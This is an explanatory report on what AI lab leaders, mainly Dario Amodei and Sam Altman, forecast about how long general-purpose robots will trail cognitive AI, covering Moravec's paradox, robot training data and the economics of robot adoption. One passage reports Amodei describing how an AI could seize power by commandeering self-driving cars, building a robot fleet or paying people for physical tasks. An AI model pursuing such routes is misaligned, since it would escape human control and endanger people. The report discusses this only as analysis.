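# What AI lab leaders say about how long robots will trail digital AI

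## What does it mean to say that robots will trail AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of the work that people do on computers, such as writing software, analyzing data and drafting documents. AI that does this kind of work is called cognitive AI. Machines that clean kitchens, wire houses or lift patients have developed more slowly, and many forecasters expect AI to match people at computer work some time before robots match them at physical work. The robotics lag is the time between those two events. The heads of the leading AI companies often give a date for the first event, but they date the second less often, and usually in passing.

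Digital and physical work can look more similar than they are. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the example of picking up a glass. An AI system may correctly explain how to do this but be unable to estimate the glass's weight, find a stable grip, notice when the glass starts to slip or adjust the force of the fingers. Practice is also harder in the physical world, because a spilled chemical or a broken part can't be easily undone, while a program can restart a simulated attempt from a saved state.

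### Moravec's paradox

The idea that robots will trail AI is much older than today's AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) observed in *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to bring a computer up to an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give one "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". People now call this Moravec's paradox. For a robot that plays chess against grandmasters, for example, moving the pieces is harder than choosing the moves.

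Moravec's explanation was partly evolutionary. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to make people good at it. The rest of the explanation was about computing power, and *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) estimates how much robots would need. The retina reports on about a million regions of an image ten times a second, or 10 million detections a second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina alone takes more than a billion instructions a second. Moravec extended the estimate to the whole brain, which he called risky, and got about 100 trillion instructions a second. For decades, research robots had relied on computers that ran about one million instructions a second.

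Even Moravec found it hard to turn this idea into a date. In May 1998 he posted the preface to a new book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, and conceded that the near-term projections of *Mind Children* had held up, with the big exception that there were still no mobile robots to help around the house. He now predicted small vacuum robots by 2005 and multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010. The vacuum robots came on time. Moravec thought the universal robots would need only 5 billion instructions a second to do almost any simple chore, but they had not arrived by 2010, even though computers had reached that speed.

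A shortage of computing power cannot fully explain why robots trail AI. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI estimates that the brain performs between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations a second, roughly what a single H100, a common AI chip, can do. Leading AI systems also learn from far more data than any person takes in. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms, and that its advantage should be greatest in skills that are both old in evolutionary terms and vital to survival, namely perception and movement. People underestimate how hard these skills are because almost everyone has them to a similar degree, whereas a few people are far better than the rest at mathematics. Erdil therefore expects AI to take over research, software engineering and large parts of management early, and the work of car mechanics,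 plumbers and surgeons late.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) rejects the paradox. Nobody has tested it, which would mean plotting how hard a sample of tasks is for people against how hard the same tasks are for machines. Narayanan suspects that the pattern comes from which tasks researchers find interesting. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and machines, like tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, like predicting stock prices, but AI researchers rarely discuss either sort. Without those, the remaining tasks will seem to show that what is easy for people is hard for machines. Narayanan also points out that computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, improved abruptly around 2012 thanks to deep learning, whose main ideas dated from before Moravec's book. Robotics could improve just as abruptly, and Narayanan calls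 it "false comfort" to assume otherwise.

Robots have trailed digital AI so far, and Narayanan's criticism does not change that. But it does mean the paradox is a poor guide to how much longer they will trail, which is what the lab leaders are forecasting.

### How today's robots learn

Current hopes for a general-purpose robot, one that can do many different physical tasks in places nobody prepared for it, rest largely on robot foundation models, which are large neural networks that control a robot across many tasks. A popular kind is the vision-language-action model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how these models work. Developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it on recordings of robots at work until it produces movements as well as words, or instead of them. The model takes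 in camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and the current position of the robot's joints, and returns a short sequence of movements. It plans a little ahead because it may compute only a few times a second, while the robot needs new commands tens of times a second to move smoothly.

Other robot foundation models build on video generators. They predict what will happen next in the scene and use the prediction to help choose an action (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, 2026).

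Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, for example with hand controllers or by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies. The system records the camera footage and the robot's movements, and the model learns to produce similar movements in similar situations. Collecting data this way is slow. Kadam and Parsa put the training data of one well-known model, π0, at about 10,000 hours, which would take one operator about five years of full-time work.

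Text is far more plentiful than robot data. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) compares the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train a large language model with the roughly one million episodes in the largest robot datasets, where an episode is one recorded attempt at a task. Simulation costs less, but it often misses the complexity of real surroundings. Still, the supply of robot data is growing fast. The Xiaomi model learned from more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, and developers increasingly add video of people doing things with their hands. However, Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores are unreliable and fail after small changes to the scene.

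Teleoperation also matters for judging forecasts. A person may be remotely controlling a robot that folds shirts in a video, in which case the video provides evidence about the robot's body but little about its AI. In an interview on February 13, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a person can learn to teleoperate current robots, while current AI models can't do so very productively. If a person can do a task well by teleoperating a robot, the hardware is adequate for that task and the robot lacks only the AI to control it.

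### Whose forecasts

The frontier lab leaders run the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Besides Amodei, they include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who heads both an AI lab and a robot maker. The heads of several other AI companies have also spoken on the subject.

Few AI lab leaders are roboticists. Amodei, for example, has a background in biology. Their views are still useful because they see new models before the public does and decide how much to spend on the next ones. The lag also depends on when cognitive AI arrives, and they are as well informed about that as anyone. Amodei told Patel that when a lab head can see things others cannot, it is probably due more to watching events inside the company and having to make decisions than to any great research insight, which is hard to come by while running a company of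 2,500 people.

Lab leaders also have products to sell and money to raise, and industry insiders typically expect much faster progress than outsiders do. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) contrasts Amodei, who thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years, with the economist William Nordhaus, who thought it might take more than a century. Erdil's own median estimate was about 20 years, for a somewhat different event, the full automation of remote work. Any excess optimism among lab leaders would cancel out when one date is subtracted from the other only if it were the same for cognitive AI and robots, and there is no particular reason to think it is.

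### Two milestones

Speakers measure the lag from different starting points and to different end points. The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on whether physical skill counts. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, so AGI could arrive while robots were still clumsy. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, one of several collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires systems usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open how much manual work is included. Hassabis sets a demanding standard. *Unsocial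 Intelligence* (2024) treats the choice of definition as a value judgment about which kinds of work matter.

If the definition of AGI includes the ability to do physical work as well as a person, robots cannot trail AGI, because AGI will not have arrived until robots can do that work. Two speakers who define AGI differently may therefore give different lags while expecting the same events in the same years.

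The physical end point varies even more. The easiest to reach is a striking demonstration, such as a robot that tidies a room on film. It requires only one success under favorable conditions, so it shows little about how often the robot fails.

A robot that does useful tasks is a higher bar, though a vague one. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 10, 2025), Altman wrote that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world". Industrial robots have done such tasks for decades, so he must have meant something more general, but he doesn't specify how many tasks, how reliably or in what surroundings. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) ranks robots on a five-level scale. At level 3 a robot completes general tasks under certain conditions, at level 4 it robustly handles a broad range of tasks it has never seen, and at level 5 it can meet a wide range of people's daily needs.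 A robot below level 4 could do useful work in a warehouse and fit Altman's description.

Other statements are about robots becoming common in public. Altman told Bloomberg, in remarks quoted by Hola, that the world had not yet had its "humanoid robots moment", and described a street on which seven robots walk past. To fill the streets, humanoid robots, which are roughly human in shape, would have to be cheap, safe and plentiful as well as capable. Stanford University reports average selling prices as high as $200,000 in 2024, and lists battery life and safety among the remaining barriers to household use. It also notes that other kinds of robot do many jobs better. Machines could therefore take over much physical work without humanoids becoming common in public.

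The last milestone is an industry that earns trillions of dollars. It depends on diffusion, the spread of a working technology through the economy, which takes factories, customers and time. Amodei distinguishes capability from diffusion even for AI without a body. Fortune (2026) quotes him as expecting that "a country of geniuses" in a data center, meaning many copies of an AI smarter than top experts, could exist within one to two years, and that trillions in revenue might follow one or two years later, or conceivably five. Two people who agree about the technology could thus give forecasts up to five years apart if one is predicting the capability and the other the revenue.

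### Stated and inferred lags

Some speakers state a lag outright, as Amodei did when he told Patel to "maybe tack on another year or two" for robotics. A stated lag is the better evidence because the speaker has thought about the interval itself, but the reader still has to work out which two events it separates.

More often, a speaker gives two dates, and the reader has to subtract to find the lag. Altman's essay, for example, places agents that do "real cognitive work" in 2025, systems that can figure out novel insights in 2026, and the useful robots in 2027. The lag is two years counting from the agents, or one counting from the novel insights. Neither figure is quite the robotics lag, because neither starting point is AI that matches people across cognitive work. Altman also thought the insights would "likely" come in 2026 but only that the robots "may" come in 2027, so the one-year figure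 compares a probable date with a possible one.

Ranges make the lag even harder to work out. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI between 2028 and 2030 and capable robots between 2029 and 2033. The lag could be anything from minus one year, if robots arrive in 2029 and AGI in 2030, to five years, if AGI arrives in 2028 and robots in 2033. The midpoints of the two ranges, 2029 and 2031, suggest a lag of two years, but this is only a summary of the ranges and not a lag the forecaster stated.

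The forecaster may well mean something narrower. Suppose they believe robots will follow AGI by one to three years, whenever AGI comes. If AGI came in 2028, robots would arrive between 2029 and 2031, and if it came in 2030, they would arrive between 2031 and 2033. Together these give the example's range of 2029 to 2033. But a forecaster who thinks the two technologies have little to do with each other could give the same four dates and mean that robots might come first. Readers need the forecaster's reasons or a stated lag to tell which view the forecaster holds.

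Dates from different interviews need even more care. A lab leader may give a date for AGI in one interview, then change their mind about it before giving a date for robots in another. Subtracting the first date from the second would count that change as part of the lag.

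## How long a lag does Dario Amodei of Anthropic expect?

Amodei has put the lag at one or two years. In the interview of February 13, 2026, Patel asked him whether robotics would be "quickly solved" once the country of geniuses existed. Amodei replied that AI would revolutionize robotics, and said to "maybe tack on another year or two". He made the remark in passing, during a long exchange about how AI companies will earn a profit, and didn't say what he was adding the time to.

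### Why he expects robots to follow quickly

Patel reasoned that since people can learn to teleoperate today's robots, an AI that could learn as a person does should solve robotics at once. Amodei thought human-like learning was only one of several ways to solve it.

He started with generalization, in which a model trained on many tasks becomes able to do others it never practiced. Developers could train a model on many video games, whose controls resemble a robot's, on many simulated robots, or on operating a computer screen, and the skill might carry over to real machines. Earlier in the interview he had explained why he expects this to work. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, was trained on a narrow body of text, much of it fan fiction as he remembered it, and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 was trained on a broad range of internet text and began to do things it had not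 been specifically trained to do. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, which amounts to a rough form of linear regression.

Amodei thinks reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, is now going through the same change. Developers started with math contests, moved on to code and are adding many other tasks. In his view, a model that had practiced enough of them would treat a robot as one more unfamiliar thing to operate.

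A model might also learn to use a robot while operating it. Language models can already learn a task from examples in their context, the material they can take in at one time, and Amodei estimated that a million tokens of context can be equivalent to days of human learning. Or developers might achieve continual learning, where a model keeps learning from its work as an employee does. He saw a good chance of that within a year or two, though he doubted it would be necessary.

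Any one of these would be enough, so Amodei could be wrong about some of them and still be right about robots. But they share the assumption that controlling a body is much like the tasks AI already handles. Video games and computer screens let a model practice reacting to what it sees, but not to what it feels, such as a glass starting to slip.

The generalization argument gained some support later in 2026. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November, after rising from 17% to 25% over the whole previous year. But Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks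 on real robots remain unsolved.

Language models' skills don't all carry over to robots. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rates don't predict what would happen in a real home. But the results show that a model can choose the right action in writing and still fail to carry it out with a robot. In *Project Fetch*, which describes an Anthropic experiment with a robot dog, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) also wrote that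 language models were far from having solved robotics.

Amodei also expects a short lag because he thinks AI will improve robot hardware as well as control. He told Patel that models would become much better than people at designing robots. Better designs matter most for jobs that today's robot bodies can't do even when a skilled person teleoperates them.

### From the remark to a date

The remark implies a date only when combined with Amodei's forecast for the country of geniuses. Patel had asked him when an AI would be as good as a human video editor with six months' experience. Amodei said that the country of geniuses would be able to do this, and guessed that it was one to two years away, "maybe one to three". He called this a hunch and put it at about 50/50. He was 95% or 99% confident that it would happen within ten years.

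Counting from February 2026, Amodei's estimate of one to three years puts powerful AI between early 2027 and early 2029. Adding a lag of one to two years puts the robots between early 2028 and early 2031. That range spans three years, two from his uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive and one from his uncertainty about the lag.

Amodei gave even odds for powerful AI but no odds for the robots. If the lag were certain to be no more than two years, the chance of robots by early 2031 would be at least about even. But he said "maybe", and any doubt about the lag lowers that chance. His forecast also allows for robots arriving later. If powerful AI took the full ten years, it would arrive in early 2036, and robots would follow in 2037 or 2038.

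### Capable robots or a trillion-dollar industry?

All this assumes that the year or two is the gap between powerful AI and capable robots, but Amodei may have meant something else. He first said that once models had the necessary skills, they would revolutionize both the design and the control of robots. He then asked himself whether the robotics industry would also generate trillions of dollars in revenue, and said it would, with the same "extremely fast, but not infinitely fast diffusion" that he expects for AI in general. He added the year or two only after that, when he returned to whether robotics would be revolutionized.

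The remark could therefore describe any of three intervals:

| Start of the "year or two" | End of the "year or two" | Dates for the end |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Capable robots | Early 2028 to early 2031 |
| Powerful AI | Robotics industry earns trillions | Early 2028 to early 2031 |
| AI industry earns trillions | Robotics industry earns trillions | Early 2029 to about the start of 2032 |

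The dates in the last row rest on two other things he told Patel. He thought trillions in AI revenue might follow powerful AI by a year or two, which would put the trillions in early 2028 at the earliest. He also found it hard to see how they wouldn't arrive before 2030. Adding another year or two gives a range of early 2029 to about the start of 2032. In both rows that end in revenue, capable robots would have to come before the revenue, because customers won't spend trillions on robots that don't work.

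Amodei's wording slightly favors the reading that the lag ends when capable robots exist, because he had just used "revolutionized" for their design and control. But he was answering loosely, and probably meant the whole delay between powerful AI and robots that make a large difference in the world. If so, the year or two includes some time for robots to spread, and he expects the purely technical lag to be shorter.

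His view of how AI spreads comes largely from selling software. He describes two fast exponential curves, one for what the models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. By his account, Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. But large companies adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months later than startups. The large companies' lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and their leaders have to explain the purchase to the managers below them and plan its rollout to thousands of developers.

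Patel objected that people use diffusion as an excuse when a model can't do the job. He argued that companies hire people all the time, and that a new employee should be harder to bring in than an AI that can read all of a firm's internal messages in minutes. Amodei agreed that some people use the word that way, but said adoption takes time even when the product works.

For robots, Patel's objection matters less than the time it takes to build them. A software company can serve a new customer by running another copy of its model, but a robot maker has to build another robot. Amodei knows this kind of delay from buying computing power. He told Patel that a data center takes a year or two to build, and that the industry's computing capacity grows about threefold a year despite enormous spending by the companies buying it. If robot factories took as long as data centers, building them would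 use up the whole year or two of lag that Amodei expects before they had produced many robots. A trillion-dollar robotics industry that soon after powerful AI is much less plausible than a small number of very capable robots.

### What powerful AI could do with existing machines

Amodei's definition of powerful AI makes the lag even harder to pin down, because it already includes some physical abilities. He repeated the definition from his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) dates to January 26, 2026, less than three weeks before the interview. As he defines it, powerful AI has no body, but it can "control existing physical tools, robots, or laboratory equipment through a computer". It can also order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, and in theory it could design robots for its own use.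 Millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world might respond too slowly for them to use all of that speed.

Anthropic had told the US government much the same in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) listed the ability to "interface with the physical world" among the properties of powerful AI, by which it meant controlling laboratory equipment, robotic systems and manufacturing tools through digital connections. It wrote that such AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, Anthropic was less cautious, writing that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Semafor reported that Amodei expected systems that could control physical equipment autonomously to reach consumers as early as the next year.

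An AI can control a machine through a digital connection without having much physical skill. For instance, it might tell a laboratory robot to run a routine that an engineer has already programmed, which is far easier than getting a robot to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. So Anthropic did not necessarily expect capable robots by early 2027.

Read literally, the essay's definition goes further. Powerful AI can carry out any remote operation its interfaces allow, better than the most capable people. Teleoperating a robot is a remote operation, so powerful AI would control robots better than anyone from the day it arrived, and robots would lag only because there were too few of them or their bodies weren't good enough. Amodei probably didn't mean to claim that much. The interfaces he lists are those of an office worker, such as video, a mouse and a keyboard, not the controls usually used for teleoperation.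 And in the interview he spoke of robotics changing "when for whatever reason the models have those skills", as if powerful AI might not have them at first.

Amodei doesn't think a lack of robots would keep powerful AI from acting in the physical world. In discussing whether AI could seize power, he says it could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or build a fleet of robots. It could also pay people to do physical tasks for it.

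### Would physical jobs be safe for long?

In the essay, Amodei addresses the lag most directly when he discusses jobs. He doubts that workers who lose office jobs to AI would be safe for long if they moved into physical work, as some people expect them to. He argues that machines already do much of the labor in manufacturing and will soon do the driving, and that powerful AI will speed up the development of robots and then control them. Physical work "may buy some time", which he would welcome, but he worries that "it won't buy much".

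He gives no number, but elsewhere in the essay he writes that slow adoption of AI by companies will also "merely buy us time", and there he gives timeframes. He thinks powerful AI may be one or two years away, yet allows one to five years for AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs. So by buying time, Amodei can mean a few years. That fits the year or two he gave Patel, though the two statements are hardly separate evidence, since he made them less than three weeks apart.

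Manufacturing and driving are weak examples for Amodei's case. Most factory robots repeat a few movements in a space designed around them, and a self-driving car does one job. Neither is a general-purpose robot, so we can't infer much from their success about how soon a machine could do the work of a nurse or a plumber.

Anthropic's own economic research suggests a much longer wait if past trends continue. The company's *What work can robots do?* (September 30, 2026) estimates that robots can already do about three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, but mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed to today's robots, while nursing and general repair are not. Over the past 50 years, robots have become able each year to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't yet do. At that rate, it would take about 34 years to halve what remains.

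Cost is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic finds that robots can compete with human workers on price for only 0.3% of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices kept falling at their past rate. Prices have fallen by about 3% a year, according to the Korean press article *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026). At that rate, they would fall by about 70% over 40 years. If only price changed, reaching the 10% share in two years would require prices to fall by nearly half each year.

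Amodei could accept all of these figures, because he argues that past trends will stop applying once AI designs the robots. AI might well bring prices down much faster than 3% a year, but the figures show how sharply the trend would have to change for his forecast to hold. They also suggest that physical jobs could last longer than he expects even if he is right about what robots will be able to do. By 2030 a robot might be able to do most of a warehouse worker's or a cleaner's job and still cost more than the worker.

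### Has the estimate moved since February 2026?

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the steady improvement of AI with more computing power and training, held for only another year or two. That suggests powerful AI would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028, well inside the range he gave in February. Adding the lag of a year or two that he guessed in February would put robots between mid-2028 and mid-2030, but this combines a conditional forecast with an offhand guess.

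In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and argued that developers must slow down so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, set out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Wright reported in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (2026) that one of these steps was to delay the main training run of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, with a possible extension in January.

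Faster progress or a deliberate slowdown would change when powerful AI arrives, but not necessarily the lag. If robots get their skills from general models, as Amodei expects, slowing those models would also delay the robots. The lag would shrink if the leading labs slowed down while specialized robotics companies did not. A six-week delay is too short to make much difference in either case.

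## What has Sam Altman of OpenAI said about when robots will arrive?

Altman has made more forecasts about robots than Amodei has, covering several different milestones. In 2025 he expected robots to be doing useful work by 2027, but in 2026 he promised only a demonstration by then. His one dated estimate for reliable humanoid robots in everyday life pointed to the 2030s.

### OpenAI's first attempt at robots

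OpenAI worked on robots before it had a product. Its early researchers wanted ways to test whether their methods worked, and Altman recalled that they tried video games and a robot hand in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*. The robot hand project, Dactyl, trained a neural network in simulation to control a real hand. In 2019 the hand solved a Rubik's Cube, though OpenAI reported that it managed the hardest scrambles only about 20% of the time.

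In July 2021, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had closed its robotics team in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, said that AI makes huge progress where data is plentiful, and that robotics didn't have enough. OpenAI also said that other research, such as training models with human feedback, was moving faster.

Stan Ventures, a marketing company, later summarized a 2025 conversation between Altman and his brother Jack in *Sam Altman Predicts the Future of AI*. This summary puts more of the blame for the robot hand's troubles on mechanical problems. That is compatible with the earlier explanation of a data shortage, since a hand that keeps breaking also produces little data. But a company can end a data shortage by paying people to operate robots, while mechanical problems require better machines.

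### The forecasts of 2025

Altman first tied robots to 2027 at the Sequoia event in May 2025. Asked about the next few years, he guessed that agents would do real work in 2025, that AI would discover new things in 2026, and that in 2027 robots would go from a curiosity to a serious source of economic value. He said this was off the top of his head.

Later that month he spoke to Bloomberg's Emily Chang on *The Circuit*, the program named in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Says AI and Humanoid Robots Will Soon Change Jobs Forever*. He told her that the world hadn't yet had its "humanoid robots moment". He thought it wasn't far off but gave no year. *Sam Altman on humanoid robots* (Loreto, 2025) quotes him as saying that it would "feel very sci-fi". On jobs, he argued that new technology has always replaced some kinds of work with others, but that this time the change looks likely to be much faster.

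On June 10 Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, which lays out a sequence of agents in 2025, novel insights in 2026 and robots in 2027. He had given a similar sequence in May, but the essay makes a weaker claim about robots. It says only that they "may" arrive and that they will do tasks in the real world, whereas in May he had said they would create serious economic value. The essay also says that robots that can build other robots "aren't that far off", again without giving a year.

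In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says Altman's sequence is a bold prediction only if one ignores the "may" and the vagueness of "tasks in the real world". Later in the post, he drops the "may" himself and describes Altman as expecting "robots by 2028".

The conversation with Jack Altman came out the same month. According to Stan Ventures, Sam Altman thought functional, reliable humanoid robots would enter daily life in five to ten years, doing jobs such as deliveries, cleaning and warehouse work. That means between mid-2030 and mid-2035. The list of jobs and the word "reliable" may be Stan Ventures' rather than Altman's, so the milestone is less certain than the number of years.

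This estimate is consistent with the essay, because a robot that can do some real-world tasks in 2027 could take another three to eight years to become reliable enough to work around the public. Altman made both statements in the same month, but quoting only the essay makes him sound far more optimistic than quoting only the conversation.

The lag implied by Altman's longer estimate depends on when he expects AI to surpass human intelligence. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, reported that forecast in September 2025. If AI passed people in mid-2030, reliable humanoids would arrive at about the same time or up to five years later. If AI passed people sooner, the lag would be longer. Altman made the two forecasts about three months apart and never stated the lag himself.

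### OpenAI's own humanoid

Altman spoke about robots several times in early 2026 without saying when they would arrive. At a Cisco event on February 3, he said he could "imagine billions of humanoid robots" mining materials and building data centers and power plants, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says Full AI Companies Are Possible*. He was describing a possible future rather than making a forecast.

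In another interview that year, Altman described what might happen during a long lag: AI would do the thinking but would have to ask people to do physical chores, such as moving a table. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week* quotes him as calling this a "nightmare scenario". He wanted factories whose robots could be directed to make whatever was needed, and that were as general as ChatGPT is with language. So he has a reason to build robots even if they take a long time to pay off.

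Altman confirmed in late August that OpenAI would build robots. Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* says that the journalist Alex Heath reported in TIME on August 26 that OpenAI would "definitely" make humanoid robots, and that Altman believed everyone should eventually have a personal robot. Heath also hosts the Sources podcast, whose *Trailer* announced a full conversation with Altman for September 1. Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* quotes Altman as saying in that episode, "We will definitely do a humanoid." OpenAI would build robots of other shapes too. The TIME article and the podcast share an interviewer and the word "definitely", so they probably come from a single conversation and shouldn't count as two commitments. Neither included a date for the robots. Humanoid.guide adds, citing Forbes, that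 OpenAI had disclosed no prototype, delivery schedule, production target or manufacturing partner.

Within two weeks, Altman told Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, that there would be a "cool demo in 2027", with robots on the streets some years later. Fortune published the transcript on September 15 as *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Two days earlier, Dexter (2026) had already reported on the robot in *«Мы покажем что-то впечатляющее». Глава OpenAI анонсировал человекоподобного робота собственной разработки*, quoting Altman in the headline as promising to show something impressive.

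Many outlets picked up the story only in mid-October, which makes the forecast look a month newer than it is. Some also changed details. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026) merges the Fortune interview and the Sources podcast into one program. Сергеева's headline, *OpenAI назвала дату выпуска собственного гуманоидного робота*, says OpenAI has named a release date, but the summary beneath it mentions only a demonstration. Altman has not said when the robot will go on sale.

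He gave one more estimate in 2026, some time after July, on a podcast from the business publisher Colossus. According to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*, he expects robotics to have its own ChatGPT moment in two to three years, or between about mid-2028 and late 2029. ChatGPT made such an impression because anyone could try it, and he thinks the same must be true of robots. Someone would have to type a command and watch a robot do something hard, though they might not need to be in the same room. A viral video of a robot doing a trick wouldn't be enough.

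By that standard, the 2027 demonstration will be a ChatGPT moment only if the public can use the robot. Such a moment wouldn't require many robots, since a company could achieve it with one building full of machines that people command over the internet.

| When Altman said it | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Robots become a serious source of economic value | 2027 |
| May 2025 | Humanoids are a common sight on the street | Not far off |
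| June 2025 | Robots can do tasks in the real world | 2027 ("may") |
| June 2025 | Reliable humanoids in daily life | Mid-2030 to mid-2035 |
| Second half of 2026 | Ordinary people can try a capable robot | About mid-2028 to late 2029 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI demonstrates a humanoid | 2027 |
| September 2026 | Robots on the streets | Some years after 2027 |

### Has the forecast slipped?

Altman's forecast for 2027 has probably become more modest. He first predicted robots that matter to the economy, then robots that can do tasks, and then a demonstration. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first two forecasts, both from 2025, covered every company's robots, while the demonstration is only OpenAI's. Another company's robots could still do useful work in 2027. But serious economic value that year looks unlikely, given Anthropic's finding that robots can compete with workers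 on price for only 0.3% of job tasks.

Altman's longer forecasts have held up better. Robots on the streets "some years" after 2027 would be consistent with the five to ten years he gave in 2025. That timing is less consistent with his telling Bloomberg that the moment wasn't far off, but that phrase is vague enough to fit almost any date.

Cognitive AI, meanwhile, has advanced as fast as Altman predicted, or faster. He had predicted that systems capable of novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026. By September of that year, an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and he told Fortune he hadn't expected this so soon. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, greeted the company's Astra model with "Welcome to the AGI era". Altman was more careful. He accepted a definition of AGI much like the one in OpenAI's charter,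 but thought that arguing over whether a model exactly meets it distracts from how capable the models have become.

Brockman must have been counting mainly work done on a computer, since robots could still do little physical work at a competitive price. If we take him at his word and date AGI to September 2026, Altman's 2025 estimate for reliable humanoids implies a lag of just under four to just under nine years. A year earlier, Altman's forecasts implied a lag of zero to five years if AI passed people in mid-2030. The lag grew only because cognitive AI came early. Altman may well have shortened his humanoid estimate since 2025, but he hasn't published a new one.

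### Is the brain or the body holding robots back?

In 2025, according to Stan Ventures, Altman said that even with a perfect AI brain, "we still do not quite have the body". By October 2026 he was emphasizing the brain instead. Parvez (2026) reports in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* that Altman said the brain is harder to create than the robot itself. According to Ubergizmo, the difficulty is that the robot has to make sense of complicated surroundings in real time while following a person's commands.

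The two statements can both be true. Robots may lack both a good enough body and a good enough brain, with the brain harder to build. Hardware also improved between the statements, and Altman may have changed his mind as OpenAI's engineers got to work. But his interests changed too. In 2025 OpenAI had no humanoid to promote. A year later it was entering a market where Tesla and others had years of experience building bodies, so it suited OpenAI for the brain to matter most.

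How long robots trail digital AI depends on whether the main obstacle is the robot's body or its brain. If it is the body, progress depends on motors, hands, batteries and factories, and better AI helps only by designing them. If it is the brain, the lag could be short if the methods behind cognitive AI also work for robots.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised some doubt about when robots will arrive. In a 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said OpenAI had stopped offering video generation because its video model, Sora, is on "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, and the company didn't have enough computing power to pursue both for consumer and business products. OpenAI prioritized GPT but continued Sora research for robotics. Brockman was sure robotics would be transformative, but he described it as "still a little bit in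 the research phase" and gave no date for robots. He was more definite about text models, saying OpenAI had settled the question of how far they could go: "it is going to go to AGI".

So in early 2026 OpenAI expected to reach AGI with one kind of model while developing robots partly with another, which had lower priority for computing power. That alone could make robots arrive later, even if they were no harder to develop than AI for office work. Amodei, by contrast, expects general models to learn robot control much as they learn other skills.

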